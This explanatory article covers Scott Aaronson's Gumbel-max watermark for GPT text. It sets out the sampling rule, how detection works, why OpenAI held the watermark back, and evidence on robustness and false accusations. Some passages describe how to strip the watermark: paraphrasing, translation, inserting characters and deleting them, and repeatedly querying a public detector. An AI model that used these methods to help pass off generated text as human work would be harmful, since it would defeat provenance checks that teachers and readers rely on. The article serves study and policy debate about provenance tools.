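# Scott Aaronson's Watermark for GPT Text and Why OpenAI Did Not Deploy It

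## How Aaronson's watermark works

A text watermark is a statistical signal hidden in a language model's choice of words, which a program with a secret key can use to test whether a passage came from that model. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, designed one for OpenAI's GPT models in autumn 2022, during a year's leave at the company. He explained in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that November that he wanted to make it much harder to pass off GPT's output as human writing. He had in mind students who hand in generated essays, propagandists who flood blogs with plausible comments, and people who imitate someone else's style to incriminate them. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype that gave a reasonable signal after a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Aaronson never published a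 paper on the scheme, and wrote in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026) that by the time he sat down to do so, the field seemed to have absorbed the idea and moved beyond it. OpenAI did not deploy it, and textGrain, the text watermark it announced in October 2026, uses a different design.

The public record of the scheme consists of Aaronson's talks, slides and blog posts, and papers in which other people restate and prove his results. One of the talks was at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, which Aaronson (2023) mentioned in *Palate cleanser*. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, gives a full statement with proofs. Researchers usually call the scheme the Gumbel-max watermark, while Aaronson calls it "Gumbel softmax". *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) describes it as one of the most influential watermarks and a baseline in many studies.

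### How a model picks a token

A language model writes one token at a time. GPT's vocabulary in 2022 held about 100,000 tokens, including punctuation marks and fragments of words. At each step, the neural network uses the text so far to assign every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate, ordinary program on OpenAI's server then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the program always picks the most probable token. Above zero, the same prompt will usually produce a different answer each time.

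Aaronson's scheme changes only the random draw that selects each token. It leaves the network itself unchanged, so he could prove theorems about the scheme without understanding how the network arrives at its probabilities. The program replaces ordinary random numbers with the output of a pseudorandom function, which turns a secret key and some input into numbers that look random to anyone without the key. Someone who has the key can compute the same numbers again later.

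For each candidate token i, the function takes the key, the last few tokens of the text and the candidate itself, and returns a number r_i between 0 and 1. In April 2023 Aaronson told Daniel Filan, the host of the AXRP podcast, that OpenAI's version used runs of five tokens, made up of the candidate and the four tokens before it. If the runs were one token long, each token would get the same number everywhere and the model would lean towards a fixed set of words, which a reader might notice. With runs of several hundred tokens, a short excerpt would carry no signal, and one changed word would spoil every run that contained it. Aaronson's rule of thumb was that if an editor might change one word in every K, the run should be as long as possible while staying shorter than K.

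### The selection rule

Suppose first that the model rates several tokens as equally probable. The program can then choose the one with the largest r. The choice looks like a fair draw to an outsider, but someone with the key can check afterwards that the chosen tokens have unusually high values of r.

When the probabilities differ, this simple version fails, because a token with a 1% probability would come up as often as one with 90%. Aaronson wrote down the properties he wanted and worked backwards to a rule that has them. If p_i is the model's probability for token i, the program picks the token with the largest value of

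r_i^(1/p_i).

Since r_i lies below 1, raising it to a high power shrinks it. A token with a small p_i faces a large exponent, so it wins only if its r_i happens to be very close to 1. Take a choice among three tokens:

| Token | Model's probability p | Pseudorandom number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

The watermark selects the second token, although the model gave the first a higher probability. Different preceding tokens would produce different r values, and the watermark might then select another token.

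What makes the rule useful is that token i still wins with probability exactly p_i. The proof is short. Treat the r values as independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is how they look without the key, and suppose that token i has drawn the value r. It beats another token j if r_j^(1/p_j) is less than r^(1/p_i), or, rearranging, if r_j is less than r^(p_j/p_i). An evenly spread random number falls below any given level between 0 and 1 with probability equal to that level, so token i beats token j with probability r^(p_j/p_i). It has to beat all the others at once, and because the numbers are independent these probabilities multiply, which means that their exponents add. The other tokens' probabilities sum to 1 − p_i, so the exponents sum to (1 − p_i)/p_i, or 1/p_i − 1. It remains to average over all the values r might have taken:

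∫₀¹ r^(1/p_i − 1) dr = p_i.

*A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) contains a proof along these lines. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes the same rule as a race. Each candidate runs a lane of length −ln r_i at speed p_i, and the first to finish becomes the next token. In the example, the finishing times are 1.02, 0.35 and 3.47, so the second token is chosen again. The name "Gumbel-max" comes from a third form of the rule, an older trick for sampling from a list of probabilities, which adds random Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each probability and picks the item with the largest result. Fu's *Theory Proofs for Aaronson's LLM Water Mark Method* goes through the algebra that turns one form into the other.

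A watermark with this property is called distortion-free, meaning that, averaged over possible keys, each token keeps exactly the probability that the model gave it. *Watermarking GenAI (Part 2)*, a set of lecture slides (Wang, 2025), uses a simpler example to show how the text can still carry a signal. To make an event happen with probability 0.7, we can draw a random number Y between 0 and 1 and let the event happen whenever Y is below 0.7. The event has a 70% chance of happening as far as anyone who doesn't know Y can tell, but someone who knows Y can predict the outcome with certainty, and the secret key plays the role of Y in the watermark.

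The best-known alternative to Aaronson's watermark, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, uses the key to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at each step, then raises the probability of every green token. Its detector counts green tokens. Because this scheme changes the model's probabilities, the operator has to accept worse text to get a stronger signal. Aaronson's rule avoids this tradeoff for any single choice of token, though that guarantee weakens over many choices made with the same key.

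### Detection

To test a passage, the detector goes through it token by token, recomputes the r value of each token that actually appears, and adds up

−ln(1 − r).

This score is small for most values of r and rises steeply as r approaches 1. A token with r = 0.5 contributes 0.69, one with r = 0.9 contributes 2.30, and one with r = 0.99 contributes 4.61. Aaronson used this scoring function, and later researchers have proposed others.

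If a text has no watermark, its author chose the words without regard to the key, so the r values are random and the score averages 1 per token. The total score follows a gamma distribution, so the operator can calculate in advance the threshold for any chosen false positive rate (the share of unwatermarked texts that the detector wrongly flags).

Watermarked text scores higher because the sampler tends to choose tokens with large r values. The increase depends on the chosen token's probability. Sander and colleagues show that a token of probability p adds, on average, the harmonic number H_(1/p). When 1/p is a whole number k, this is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k. For example, if k tokens are equally probable, the sampler chooses the one with the largest of k random numbers, and the average score of the largest is that sum. When 1/p is not a whole number, an integral gives the value. A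 token to which the model gave a probability of 99% adds about 1.007 on average, hardly more than in unmarked text. A 50% token adds 1.5, and a 10% token adds 2.93. In the three-token example, the average over all the possible choices is 1.78.

These harmonic numbers also explain why Aaronson's analysis involved the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. He mentioned the constant in the 2022 lecture and promised details soon, but he had not explained it when a reader of his blog asked in August 2026 where it came from. Another reader posted ChatGPT's answer, which was that the expected score is a harmonic number. For large k, the harmonic number H_k is close to ln k + 0.577, so a winning token that had one chance in a hundred adds about 4.61 + 0.58, or 5.19, to the expected score.

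The detector needs neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities. The probabilities affect which token the program chooses, but the detector's score uses only each token's r value, which depends only on the key and the few tokens around it. When a reader of Aaronson's blog objected that a user can cut off the prompt and the opening lines of an answer, which changes the next-token probabilities, Aaronson replied that this was in some sense the main technical problem his scheme solved. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) point out that an earlier method for hiding messages in a language model's output did require the reader to have the probabilities, which is unrealistic for someone checking an essay. Because the score is a sum over short runs of tokens, the watermark can still be detected after someone changes a few words or reorders sentences,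 but not after another model thoroughly rewords the text.

In an artificial text where every token is an even choice between two, about 170 tokens are enough to limit false positives and false negatives to one in a thousand each. Watermarked text scores an average of 1.5 per token and unmarked text an average of 1, so over 170 tokens the average totals are 255 and 170, with standard deviations of about 14.6 and 13. A threshold of 210 is roughly 3.1 standard deviations from each average. By the normal approximation, about 0.1% of unmarked texts will score above it and 0.1% of watermarked texts below it. Cutting both error rates to one in ten thousand would take about 250 tokens.

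In real text, some tokens leave a much wider choice than two, but many are nearly forced by grammar or by what came before. Entropy measures how much choice the next-token probabilities leave. Aaronson told Filan he had proved that the number of tokens needed grows as 1/δ² times log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token and α is the acceptable chance of error. Entropy is squared because the watermark's contribution grows in proportion to the length of the text, while chance fluctuations grow only as its square root. The required length therefore rises much faster as entropy falls than as the acceptable chance of error does. If only one token in four were an even two-way choice and the others were completely forced, the same error rates would require about 2,500 tokens instead of 170. The few hundred tokens that Kirchner's prototype needed fall between these two cases.

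### Forced words and repeated answers

Text with very low entropy can't be usefully watermarked, because GPT has almost no choice of tokens. After "The ball rolls down the", GPT put more than 99% of its probability on "hill", and it has almost no freedom in listing the first 200 prime numbers. A token with nearly all the probability is selected almost regardless of its r value, so the watermark doesn't make a right answer wrong, but it also leaves no trace. No other design could avoid this limit. *Watermarking for Generative Models* (Mantri and Wang, 2026), notes from a course at MIT, explains that if a person answering the same question would write exactly the same text, a detector must either wrongly flag the person's copy or miss GPT's. A database of everything GPT had written, which Aaronson considered as an alternative, would have the same problem with a list of primes.

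Computer code is a middle case, and Aaronson and a programmer who commented on his blog disagreed about it without offering measurements. Aaronson expects most code to leave plenty of choice in variable names, spacing and equivalent ways of solving a small problem. The programmer was unconvinced, because formatting tools remove differences in spacing and models copy the naming habits of the code they are working on.

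The second weakness comes from using one key for everything. The distortion-free property holds on average over possible keys, but a company that fixes a key uses only one of them. The sampler is then deterministic. The same context always gives the same r values and hence the same token, so a user who submits the same prompt twice gets the same answer word for word. If a user asks the model to toss a coin, a randomly chosen key may be equally likely to produce heads or tails, but under any fixed key the same request always gives the same result. Repetition can also start within a single answer. When a run of tokens recurs, the sampler uses the same r values and tends to make the same choice, which can send the text into a loop.

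This explains an apparent contradiction. Sander and colleagues call Aaronson's scheme distortion-free, whereas Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) says that it systematically biases the model's output, in some cases enough for a reader to notice. Both are right, because the first claim is about one token averaged over keys and the second is about whole texts. The second matters more for a product that many people use many times.

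Most ways to soften the problem weaken detection somewhat. Aaronson suggested mixing watermarked choices with truly random ones. If half of the tokens in the two-way text were ordinary random draws, the detector would need about 670 tokens instead of 170 to reach the same error rates. Sander and colleagues switch at random between two keys, which doubles the number of tokens required if each key is equally likely. SynthID-Text and textGrain, the watermarks that Google DeepMind and OpenAI later adopted, also give up some signal for variety. A simpler remedy for loops within one answer is to watermark a run of tokens the first time it occurs and sample normally after that.

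Even with such repairs, an outsider who collected many answers might notice that they differed from ordinary output. Christ and colleagues understood the output of Aaronson's project to be indistinguishable from the ordinary model's only as long as nobody saw two texts that shared a run of a certain length. They proposed a stronger standard, cryptographic undetectability, which means that no efficient program without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even if it can send both any number of prompts of its choice. Their method leaves the opening of each answer unmarked until it has enough entropy to be practically unique, then uses that opening as input to the pseudorandom function, so the pseudorandom numbers are almost never reused.

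## The case for releasing it and the case for holding it back

The public learned what had become of the tool in August 2024, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's staff had argued over it for about two years and that the watermark had been ready for about a year. The Journal relied on internal documents and on people familiar with the project, one of whom said that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". The article is behind a paywall, but Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024), a post on a news site for philosophers, reprints long extracts.

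According to the internal documents, the watermark was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. That could mean the detector caught 999 in a thousand watermarked texts, wrongly flagged only one in a thousand human texts, or both. Justin Fisher, a commenter on the Daily Nous post, warned that "enough" might mean many books' worth, and that the figure did not cover essays that students had lightly edited. His worry about length looks excessive, because Kirchner's prototype gave a reasonable signal after a few hundred tokens, which is less than most essays. His worry about editing is fair, because the figure is for new text, which leaves open how well the watermark works after someone changes that text.

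The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024) gives the fullest account of the later discussions. Staff had considered giving the detector to teachers, or to outside companies that help schools detect plagiarism and AI-written work. At a meeting in early June 2024, OpenAI decided to look at less controversial alternatives. It also wanted a plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and new laws on the subject, because without one it would risk its "credibility as responsible actors".

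### The two surveys

OpenAI ran two surveys in April 2023, months before the tool was ready. *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) quotes the Journal's account of the results. In the first survey, people worldwide "supported the idea of an AI detection tool" by four to one. In the second, 69% of ChatGPT users believed that "cheating detection technology would lead to false accusations of using AI", and nearly 30% said they would "use ChatGPT less if it deployed watermarks and a ...".

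The Journal also wrote that the technology would put off nearly a third of loyal ChatGPT users. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* dates that result to April 2023 too, so both figures probably come from the same survey.

The Journal's figure is for users who would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text and a competitor did not. Many retellings left out the competitor. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) wrote only that the technology would put off nearly a third of loyal users, and The Decoder did much the same. BGR, a technology news site, went further and wrote that about a third would stop using ChatGPT.

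The survey answers suggest that OpenAI could lose users if it adopted a watermark before its rivals. They don't show how many people would object if every major chatbot had one, and they record what users expected to do, which may differ from what they would have done. The Journal also summarised the results without quoting the questions, and mentioning a rival in a question may prompt people to think about switching.

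The two surveys are compatible. Different people answered different questions, and someone may well want to be able to check other people's writing but dislike the idea of having their own checked.

### Arguments for release

Supporters of release could point to OpenAI's own promises. The Journal described employees as torn between the company's "stated commitment to transparency and their desire to attract and retain users". According to CJR, OpenAI, Google and other companies had also promised the White House in the summer of 2023 that they would develop ways for users to know when content is AI-generated. The promise was voluntary and mentioned watermarking only as an example, so it did not oblige OpenAI to release this tool, but it did make it harder to explain why a finished watermark went unused.

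Teachers had the most obvious use for the watermark. Aaronson has said repeatedly that fellow academics beg him for a way to tell whether students are using AI to cheat. In early 2023, OpenAI had offered a different kind of detector, a classifier trained to tell human from machine writing by its style. OpenAI withdrew it that summer because it was unreliable, around the time the watermark became ready.

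Aaronson told AXRP (2023) that he expected classifiers to struggle because language models learn to predict what a person would write. As models improve, a given classifier should get worse, and its makers would have to keep improving it just to maintain its accuracy. A watermark doesn't depend on the text looking artificial. His prediction about classifiers has not entirely held up. In August 2026, Aaronson wrote that he mainly sends colleagues to Pangram, a leading detector that does not use watermarks, as a first line of defence.

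Some opponents inside OpenAI feared that watermarking would make ChatGPT write worse. According to the extracts and summary in Daily Nous, it did not appear to. Aaronson, whose rule leaves each token's probability unchanged on average, recalls that this was the central point he had to explain to everyone in 2022 and 2023.

Supporters of release did not claim that the mark was impossible to remove. In a January 2025 Axios interview, *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism*, Aaronson conceded that a student could evade it by asking for an essay in French and translating it. But he said that most academic cheaters are "pretty low effort, otherwise they'd do the work", and that a watermark would be one tool among several. A Daily Nous commenter with fifteen years of teaching experience compared the watermark to a speed limit, which changes how most people drive even though some get away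 with speeding.

This defence works better for essays than for the other misuses Aaronson had in mind. He told Axios that cheating was probably the most common use of language models but not the most serious, and that he worried more about propaganda from groups such as Russian intelligence. An intelligence service has the staff and the motive to remove a watermark or to use a model that never had one. If the watermark mainly catches people who make no effort to evade it, the case for release depends mostly on its value against classroom cheating and careless spam.

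### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the method was "technically promising but has important risks we're weighing while we research alternatives". According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT* (2024), she also justified the company's caution by citing the complexities involved and the "likely impact on the broader ecosystem beyond OpenAI". She did not say what that impact would be. The Decoder suggested, as its own interpretation, that a watermark only on OpenAI's models would drive users to other models without making AI text in general any easier to identify.

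OpenAI gave the news site TechCrunch a more specific version of the statement. As quoted in Xataka On's *OpenAI Has Developed an AI Text Detector That Works Almost Flawlessly*, the company cited the risks that bad actors could get around the watermark and that it could disproportionately affect groups "like non-English speakers".

OpenAI explained the case for and against release on August 4, 2024, in an update to its May post about identifying AI-made images and audio, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It confirmed that it had a text watermark and said that it was still considering it. The method was highly accurate and held up against "localized tampering, such as paraphrasing", by which the company seems to have meant small, scattered rewordings. It was weaker against changes to the whole text, such as running it through a translation system or having another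 model reword it. Users could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then delete the characters, which breaks up the runs of tokens that the detector needs. OpenAI wrote that such methods made the watermark trivial for bad actors to circumvent.

The second objection was that the watermark could affect some groups more than others. OpenAI wrote that its research suggested this, but gave no figures. Its example was non-native English speakers, for whom the watermark might stigmatise a useful writing tool. This could happen even when the detector is correct. Someone who writes a report and asks ChatGPT to correct the English may end up with watermarked text, and a teacher or employer who sees it flagged may wrongly conclude that the person did not do the work.

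A commenter on Daily Nous extended the point to business users, arguing that watermarking could make useful work less productive if readers would reject a good government report on learning that AI helped write it. Others replied that people have no right to conceal how they made something, and that readers who would reject the report over its use of AI have a reason to be told. The two sides disagree about whether a user's wish for concealment deserves any weight, so they could agree on every fact about the watermark and still disagree about releasing it.

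OpenAI's third worry was that even a low false positive rate would produce many false positives if people applied the detector to large volumes of text. At a rate of one in a thousand, the detector would wrongly flag about a thousand of every million human-written texts. The company was therefore exploring metadata, a cryptographically signed record of where a text came from. OpenAI expected this method to produce no false positives, because nobody without the signing key can produce a valid signature, but it said it was too early to judge the work.

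The first objection also applies to metadata. In the original May post, OpenAI acknowledged that people could remove such records from images, and anyone who copies only the words of a text leaves its metadata behind, even unintentionally. OpenAI had nevertheless begun adding metadata to its DALL·E 3 images earlier in 2024, so easy removal was evidently not enough, on its own, to rule out a label. The company prioritized images, audio and video because it regarded them as riskier than text at that stage. A label on an image is also less likely than one on text to get a student accused of cheating.

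### How Aaronson explained the decision

Aaronson's account changed over four years, as hopes of a release faded. In his November 2022 lecture, he said the hope was that watermarking could "be rolled out with future GPT releases". A student in the audience asked him to delay it until May 2026, after graduation. The weakness he described was technical, since another AI could remove the signal by paraphrasing the text. When TechCrunch asked OpenAI about the lecture for *OpenAI’s attempts to watermark AI text hit limits*, the company said only that it was exploring several "provenance techniques", including watermarking.

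The AXRP interview appeared in April 2023, the same month as the surveys. In it, Aaronson again described technical limits, including translation and paraphrase. He said a watermark that survived translation might have to work at the level of ideas and style, and he wondered whether anyone would want GPT "chained to one particular way of writing". He also thought he could spend five or ten years on watermarking without fully solving it.

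In January 2025, Aaronson told Axios that every company was "leery of doing this unilaterally" because it feared losing some of its customers to other models. He said OpenAI also had its own concern. The simplest way to offer detection would be a web page where anyone could paste in a text, but the company had worried from the beginning that attackers would use it too.

In October 2025, Aaronson said in *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk to a workshop of the UK AI Safety Institute, that OpenAI had worried "(among other things)" about customers hating the idea of watermarking and leaving for a competitor. In an August 2026 blog post, he wrote that OpenAI's leadership had decided against deployment because it was "worried mostly about risks to the product", by which he meant that customers who disliked watermarking would leave for a model without it.

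Within a year, Aaronson went from giving this reason as one of several to presenting it as the main one, and he gave no new evidence for the change. He may have been more careful in the talk, or blunter on his blog. He was in a good position to hear the arguments, because his leave at OpenAI lasted two years and he spoke weekly with Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. But he wanted the tool released, worked mostly from Austin, and has not described being present when the leadership decided. He also refers readers to the Journal's article for more, so his later statements are not wholly independent of it.

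### Which reason decided it

The Journal's reporting leaves little doubt that OpenAI took the risk of losing customers seriously, since the company asked its users about it and staff weighed the answers. OpenAI's public statements of August 2024 don't mention this risk. The omission is unsurprising, because few companies would say they hadn't released a safety tool because it might lose them customers, but it doesn't show that the stated risks were pretexts. Aaronson had openly described the problem of paraphrase in 2022, long before OpenAI had to respond to the Journal.

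Several news outlets nonetheless treated the commercial motive as the likely explanation. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI was reluctant "likely due to concerns about its own business model", and TechSpot wrote that it was possibly holding back because of the effect on sales. Both were inferring this from the survey. The Journal had described employees wavering between two aims, but that doesn't establish which aim decided the matter for the people in charge.

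The reasons also overlap. One user might leave because a watermark would expose cheating, and another because it might lead to a false accusation. OpenAI would lose both customers, but only the second would illustrate the harm it described in public. More than twice as many users expected false accusations as said they would use ChatGPT less. The Journal described the alternatives that some staff preferred as "potentially less controversial among users but unproven", as quoted in *Openai chatgpt text watermark cheat detection tool*, a copy of a report by The Verge on thevergetoday.pages.dev. Users' objections clearly mattered in that discussion, but it is unclear from the phrase which ones.

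Later events don't make clear which reason held OpenAI back either. In October 2026, OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in the EU, to comply with the EU AI Act according to a note on its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). A rule that also binds competitors reduces the disadvantage of going first, which fits Aaronson's account. But OpenAI would have had to obey the law even if it had held back only because of circumvention or stigma.

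Aaronson's ranking of the motives is therefore plausible, and it remains the most direct testimony from anyone who worked on the project, but it comes from only one person. The public knows the internal documents only through what the Journal quoted or described, and those passages don't include the leadership's own reasons for the final choice.

Supporters and opponents of release agreed that the detector worked on long, unaltered text and that a determined person could remove the watermark. They disagreed about how much of the signal survives ordinary editing, how many people would do more to remove it, and how often a detector would lead to an unjust accusation, either because it flagged human writing or because someone misread a correct result. OpenAI also feared losing customers to rivals if it was the only company to watermark its text. Its survey could suggest the size of that loss,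 but OpenAI could measure it only by releasing the watermark.

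## Whether the mark survives editing, and whom it might wrongly accuse

Each score in OpenAI's version of the watermark depends on a run of five tokens, so an editor who replaces one token removes the evidence from five scores, that token's own and those of the next four. The next four lose their evidence because the detector uses the new token when it recomputes their r values and gets different numbers from the ones the sampler used.

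If an editor changes one token in ten at random, a run of five tokens survives with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the editor changes one in four, the probability drops to 24%. The length of text that the detector needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the share of runs that survive. In the artificial text where every token is an even choice between two, 170 tokens were enough before editing. The detector would need about 500 if the editor changed a tenth of the tokens, and about 3,000 if the editor changed a quarter.

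Few runs survive a translation or a thorough paraphrase, whereas rewriting a single paragraph leaves the scores in the other paragraphs as they were.

Shorter runs would make the watermark more resistant to editing. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2024) describes a variant of Kirchenbauer's green-list watermark that uses the same green list throughout, so a changed word spoils only its own score. The variant is provably twice as robust to edits as the original, in which one change can spoil two scores. But it favours the same words everywhere, the problem Aaronson used longer runs to avoid.

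### What the tests found

Nobody has published a full test of Kirchner's prototype. The closest substitute is *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026), which tests the same selection rule on 1,000 watermarked answers of about 360 tokens each, written by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The detector was set to wrongly flag one in a thousand unwatermarked texts. It missed only 1.5% of the watermarked answers after 10% of their words were replaced, but 70% after another model rephrased them.

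OpenAI has published measurements, at a target false positive rate of 1%, for textGrain, a related watermark that leaves part of each choice random even when the key is fixed. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). For mathematics, where the model has less choice of words, OpenAI wrote only that the rates were "substantially lower".

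Editing made the mark much harder to detect. 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a report in the newspaper China Science Daily, gives results for 400-token texts. The detector found the mark in 92% of unedited texts, 66% after 10% of the words were replaced with synonyms, and 17% after 25% were replaced. Such a steep fall, with three quarters of the words unchanged, fits the idea that each replacement also spoils the scores of neighbouring words.

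Changing the same share of words made the mark undetectable in 1.5% of texts under Aaronson's rule and about a third under textGrain. This difference may not be due to the rule itself, because the two experiments used different models and texts, and an older model may leave more choice at each step than OpenAI's current ones do.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, give a theoretical reason to expect some difference. They consider a text of n tokens in which editing leaves a fraction n^(−p) of the positions watermarked, and the model's chance of picking a token other than the most likely one is about n^(−q). A larger p means heavier editing, and a larger q means more predictable text. As n grows, a good enough detector can find the Gumbel-max watermark whenever 2p + q is less than 1. No detector can find the basic form of textGrain unless p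 + q is less than 1/2, which is stricter for any q above zero.

For example, in a text of 10,000 tokens with q = 1/4, the model departs from its favourite token about a tenth of the time. Ignoring constant factors, about 3% of the positions must survive for Gumbel-max and about 10% for textGrain. But reaching the Gumbel-max limit takes a more elaborate detector than Aaronson's, which just adds up scores. Adding up scores fails at p + q = 1/2 on Gumbel-max too. OpenAI's percentages therefore don't carry over to the scheme it shelved, and the theory doesn't show that this scheme, with its original detector, would have done much better on heavily edited text.

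### Whether a better watermark could resist rewording

In 2023 Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, no watermark can withstand a determined attacker. The first is that the attacker can tell whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality and that, repeated enough times, can turn one good answer into practically any other. An attacker who keeps only the changes that preserve quality ends up with something close to a random good answer, which has almost no connection to the original text or to the key. A detector that rarely flags unwatermarked text will therefore rarely flag this one. The attacker doesn't need the key, and can use a weaker model than the one that wrote the text, because judging an answer is often easier than writing it.

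Aaronson calls the assumptions plausible. The objection is that they are too strong for long, careful writing. An automatic judge may overlook small losses of quality that add up over hundreds of changes, and there may be no way to alter a well-made argument slightly without making it worse, because changing one step means changing several others at once. The theorem also puts no practical limit on the resources the attack needs. This dispute hardly matters for a watermark based on short runs of tokens, since ordinary paraphrasing already removes most of the signal, but it matters more for watermarks designed to survive paraphrasing.

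Such designs put the signal in the meaning of a passage. Many work on whole sentences, including SimMark and CoheMark, both listed in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026). In a typical scheme, a program has the model write several candidates for each sentence, represents the meaning of each candidate as a list of numbers, and keeps one whose numbers satisfy a secret rule. Rewording the sentence should change its meaning, and therefore its numbers, only a little. Generating the discarded candidates takes extra computation, and there are far fewer units to score, because a text of 400 tokens may have only about twenty sentences.

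Aaronson wrote in August 2026 that watermarking at the level of concepts "actually seems to work", though without theoretical guarantees. The textGrain paper's first author, Xiang Li, was more guarded in an interview with 樊. He named two directions for future work, watermarking concepts and combining the watermark with statistical signs of AI writing, and warned that both face considerable technical problems.

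For now, the case for watermarking depends on many people not bothering to remove the mark. Aaronson thinks a removable mark is still worth having for this reason, as does the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose post on the subject he recommends. Li similarly thinks textGrain mainly guards against people who copy and paste AI text unchanged, and does little against careful rewriting.

This is a reasonable claim about students in a hurry, but it holds only while the mark is inconvenient to remove. If writing software began to rephrase pasted text automatically, it could remove the mark, and the detector would miss even people who hadn't tried to evade it.

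### False alarms

The operator of a watermark sets the false positive rate in advance, and it is the same for every human writer, whatever their style, vocabulary or first language. This requires the detector to count each distinct run of tokens only once. Otherwise, a text that repeats a phrase twenty times adds the same random number twenty times, and an unlucky phrase can push the text over the threshold. A human author who quotes a long watermarked passage may also set off the detector, though the detection is correct for the passage itself.

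A classifier that judges style has no such guarantee. Its makers can only measure its errors on a sample of texts and hope that other writers resemble those in the sample. OpenAI released such a classifier in January 2023 and withdrew it later that year. At its release, the company reported that it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. According to Digital Trends, it also needed at least 1,000 characters to make a judgement.

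Classifiers have improved a great deal since then. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four of them on a large collection of human and AI texts. Pangram, the one Aaronson now refers colleagues to, had error rates near zero, and they mostly stayed that low on passages under 50 words and on text run through tools meant to disguise AI writing. Only Pangram could hold false positives to 0.5% without losing its ability to detect AI text. A reader of Aaronson's blog quoted an explanation that training gives today's models strong stylistic tendencies, which early models such as GPT-2 lacked, and that Pangram detects these tendencies.

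The best classifier may therefore make fewer false accusations in practice than a watermark detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate. But the watermark detector's false alarms are random, so they don't single out particular students. If a teacher checks a second, separately written essay by the same student, the chance of a false alarm is again 1%, so the detector will wrongly flag both essays only once in 10,000 cases. A classifier that mistakes a student's natural style for a machine's may well do so again, and the second result will seem to confirm the first.

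Weak detection also makes each flag less trustworthy. Imagine 1,000 essays of 400 tokens, of which 100 come straight from the model. With a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flags 95 of the AI essays and 9 human ones, so about one accusation in twelve is false. If the 100 students swap enough synonyms to bring detection down to 17%, the detector flags 17 AI essays and still flags 9 human ones, so about one accusation in three is false. A stricter threshold would reduce false accusations but miss more of the edited essays.

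### Translated and polished writing

In 2024, OpenAI worried that readers might misinterpret correct results for non-native English speakers, which is a different problem from these false alarms. How often such misinterpretation could happen depends on how many of the words the model chose.

Translation is the clearest example of how a watermark could lead to a wrongful accusation. If a student drafts an essay in Spanish and asks Claude to translate it into English, Claude chooses every word of the translation. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) confirms that such a translation carries the watermark, and that the detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Lowering the false positive rate would not help this student, because the watermark really is in the essay.

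It is less clear whether proofread text gets flagged. Stan (2026) objected in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the mark also flags text that Claude only proofread, which the EU AI Act exempts. A day later Anthropic replied, in effect, that nearly all the words are still the human author's after light proofreading, so there may be too little of the watermark to detect. 樊 wrote that textGrain marks a text even if the model has polished only a sentence or two.

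These statements are compatible, because a mark can be present but too faint to detect. When a model copies out someone's sentence and corrects a comma, almost every token is predictable and adds almost nothing to the score. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a guide from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, points out that the signal grows with the amount of rewriting, and a passage that is mostly human can eventually set off the detector. In the artificial two-way text, an essay in which the model had rewritten one sentence in five would need about 4,000 tokens for reliable detection, unless the detector also scored the rewritten sentences separately. A native speaker who has a few commas corrected is therefore fairly safe from being flagged, but someone who needs every sentence rewritten is not, and that person is more likely to be writing in a second language.

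So OpenAI's concern about unequal effects was sound. The amount of harm depends on how teachers and employers use a result. 樊 recommends that a detected mark should only start a review by a person. A positive result is not evidence of misconduct in a class where students may use AI to translate, but it is relevant evidence in a class that forbids all AI help, even if the ideas are the student's own.

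Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) goes further, arguing that the harms of watermarking fall on people who use AI properly. This has some force, because people with something to hide have the most reason to remove the mark, while honest users may not know it is there. It also weakens the case for watermarking as a way to catch lazy cheaters, since the detector can't distinguish them from people who had no reason to think they should hide anything.

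### Who may use the detector

Teachers can use a watermark only if they have access to the detector, but giving everyone access would help attackers, as OpenAI had feared from the beginning. Li told 樊 that unlimited access would let attackers keep rewriting a text and submitting it until the detector no longer found the mark, which would make the watermark worthless.

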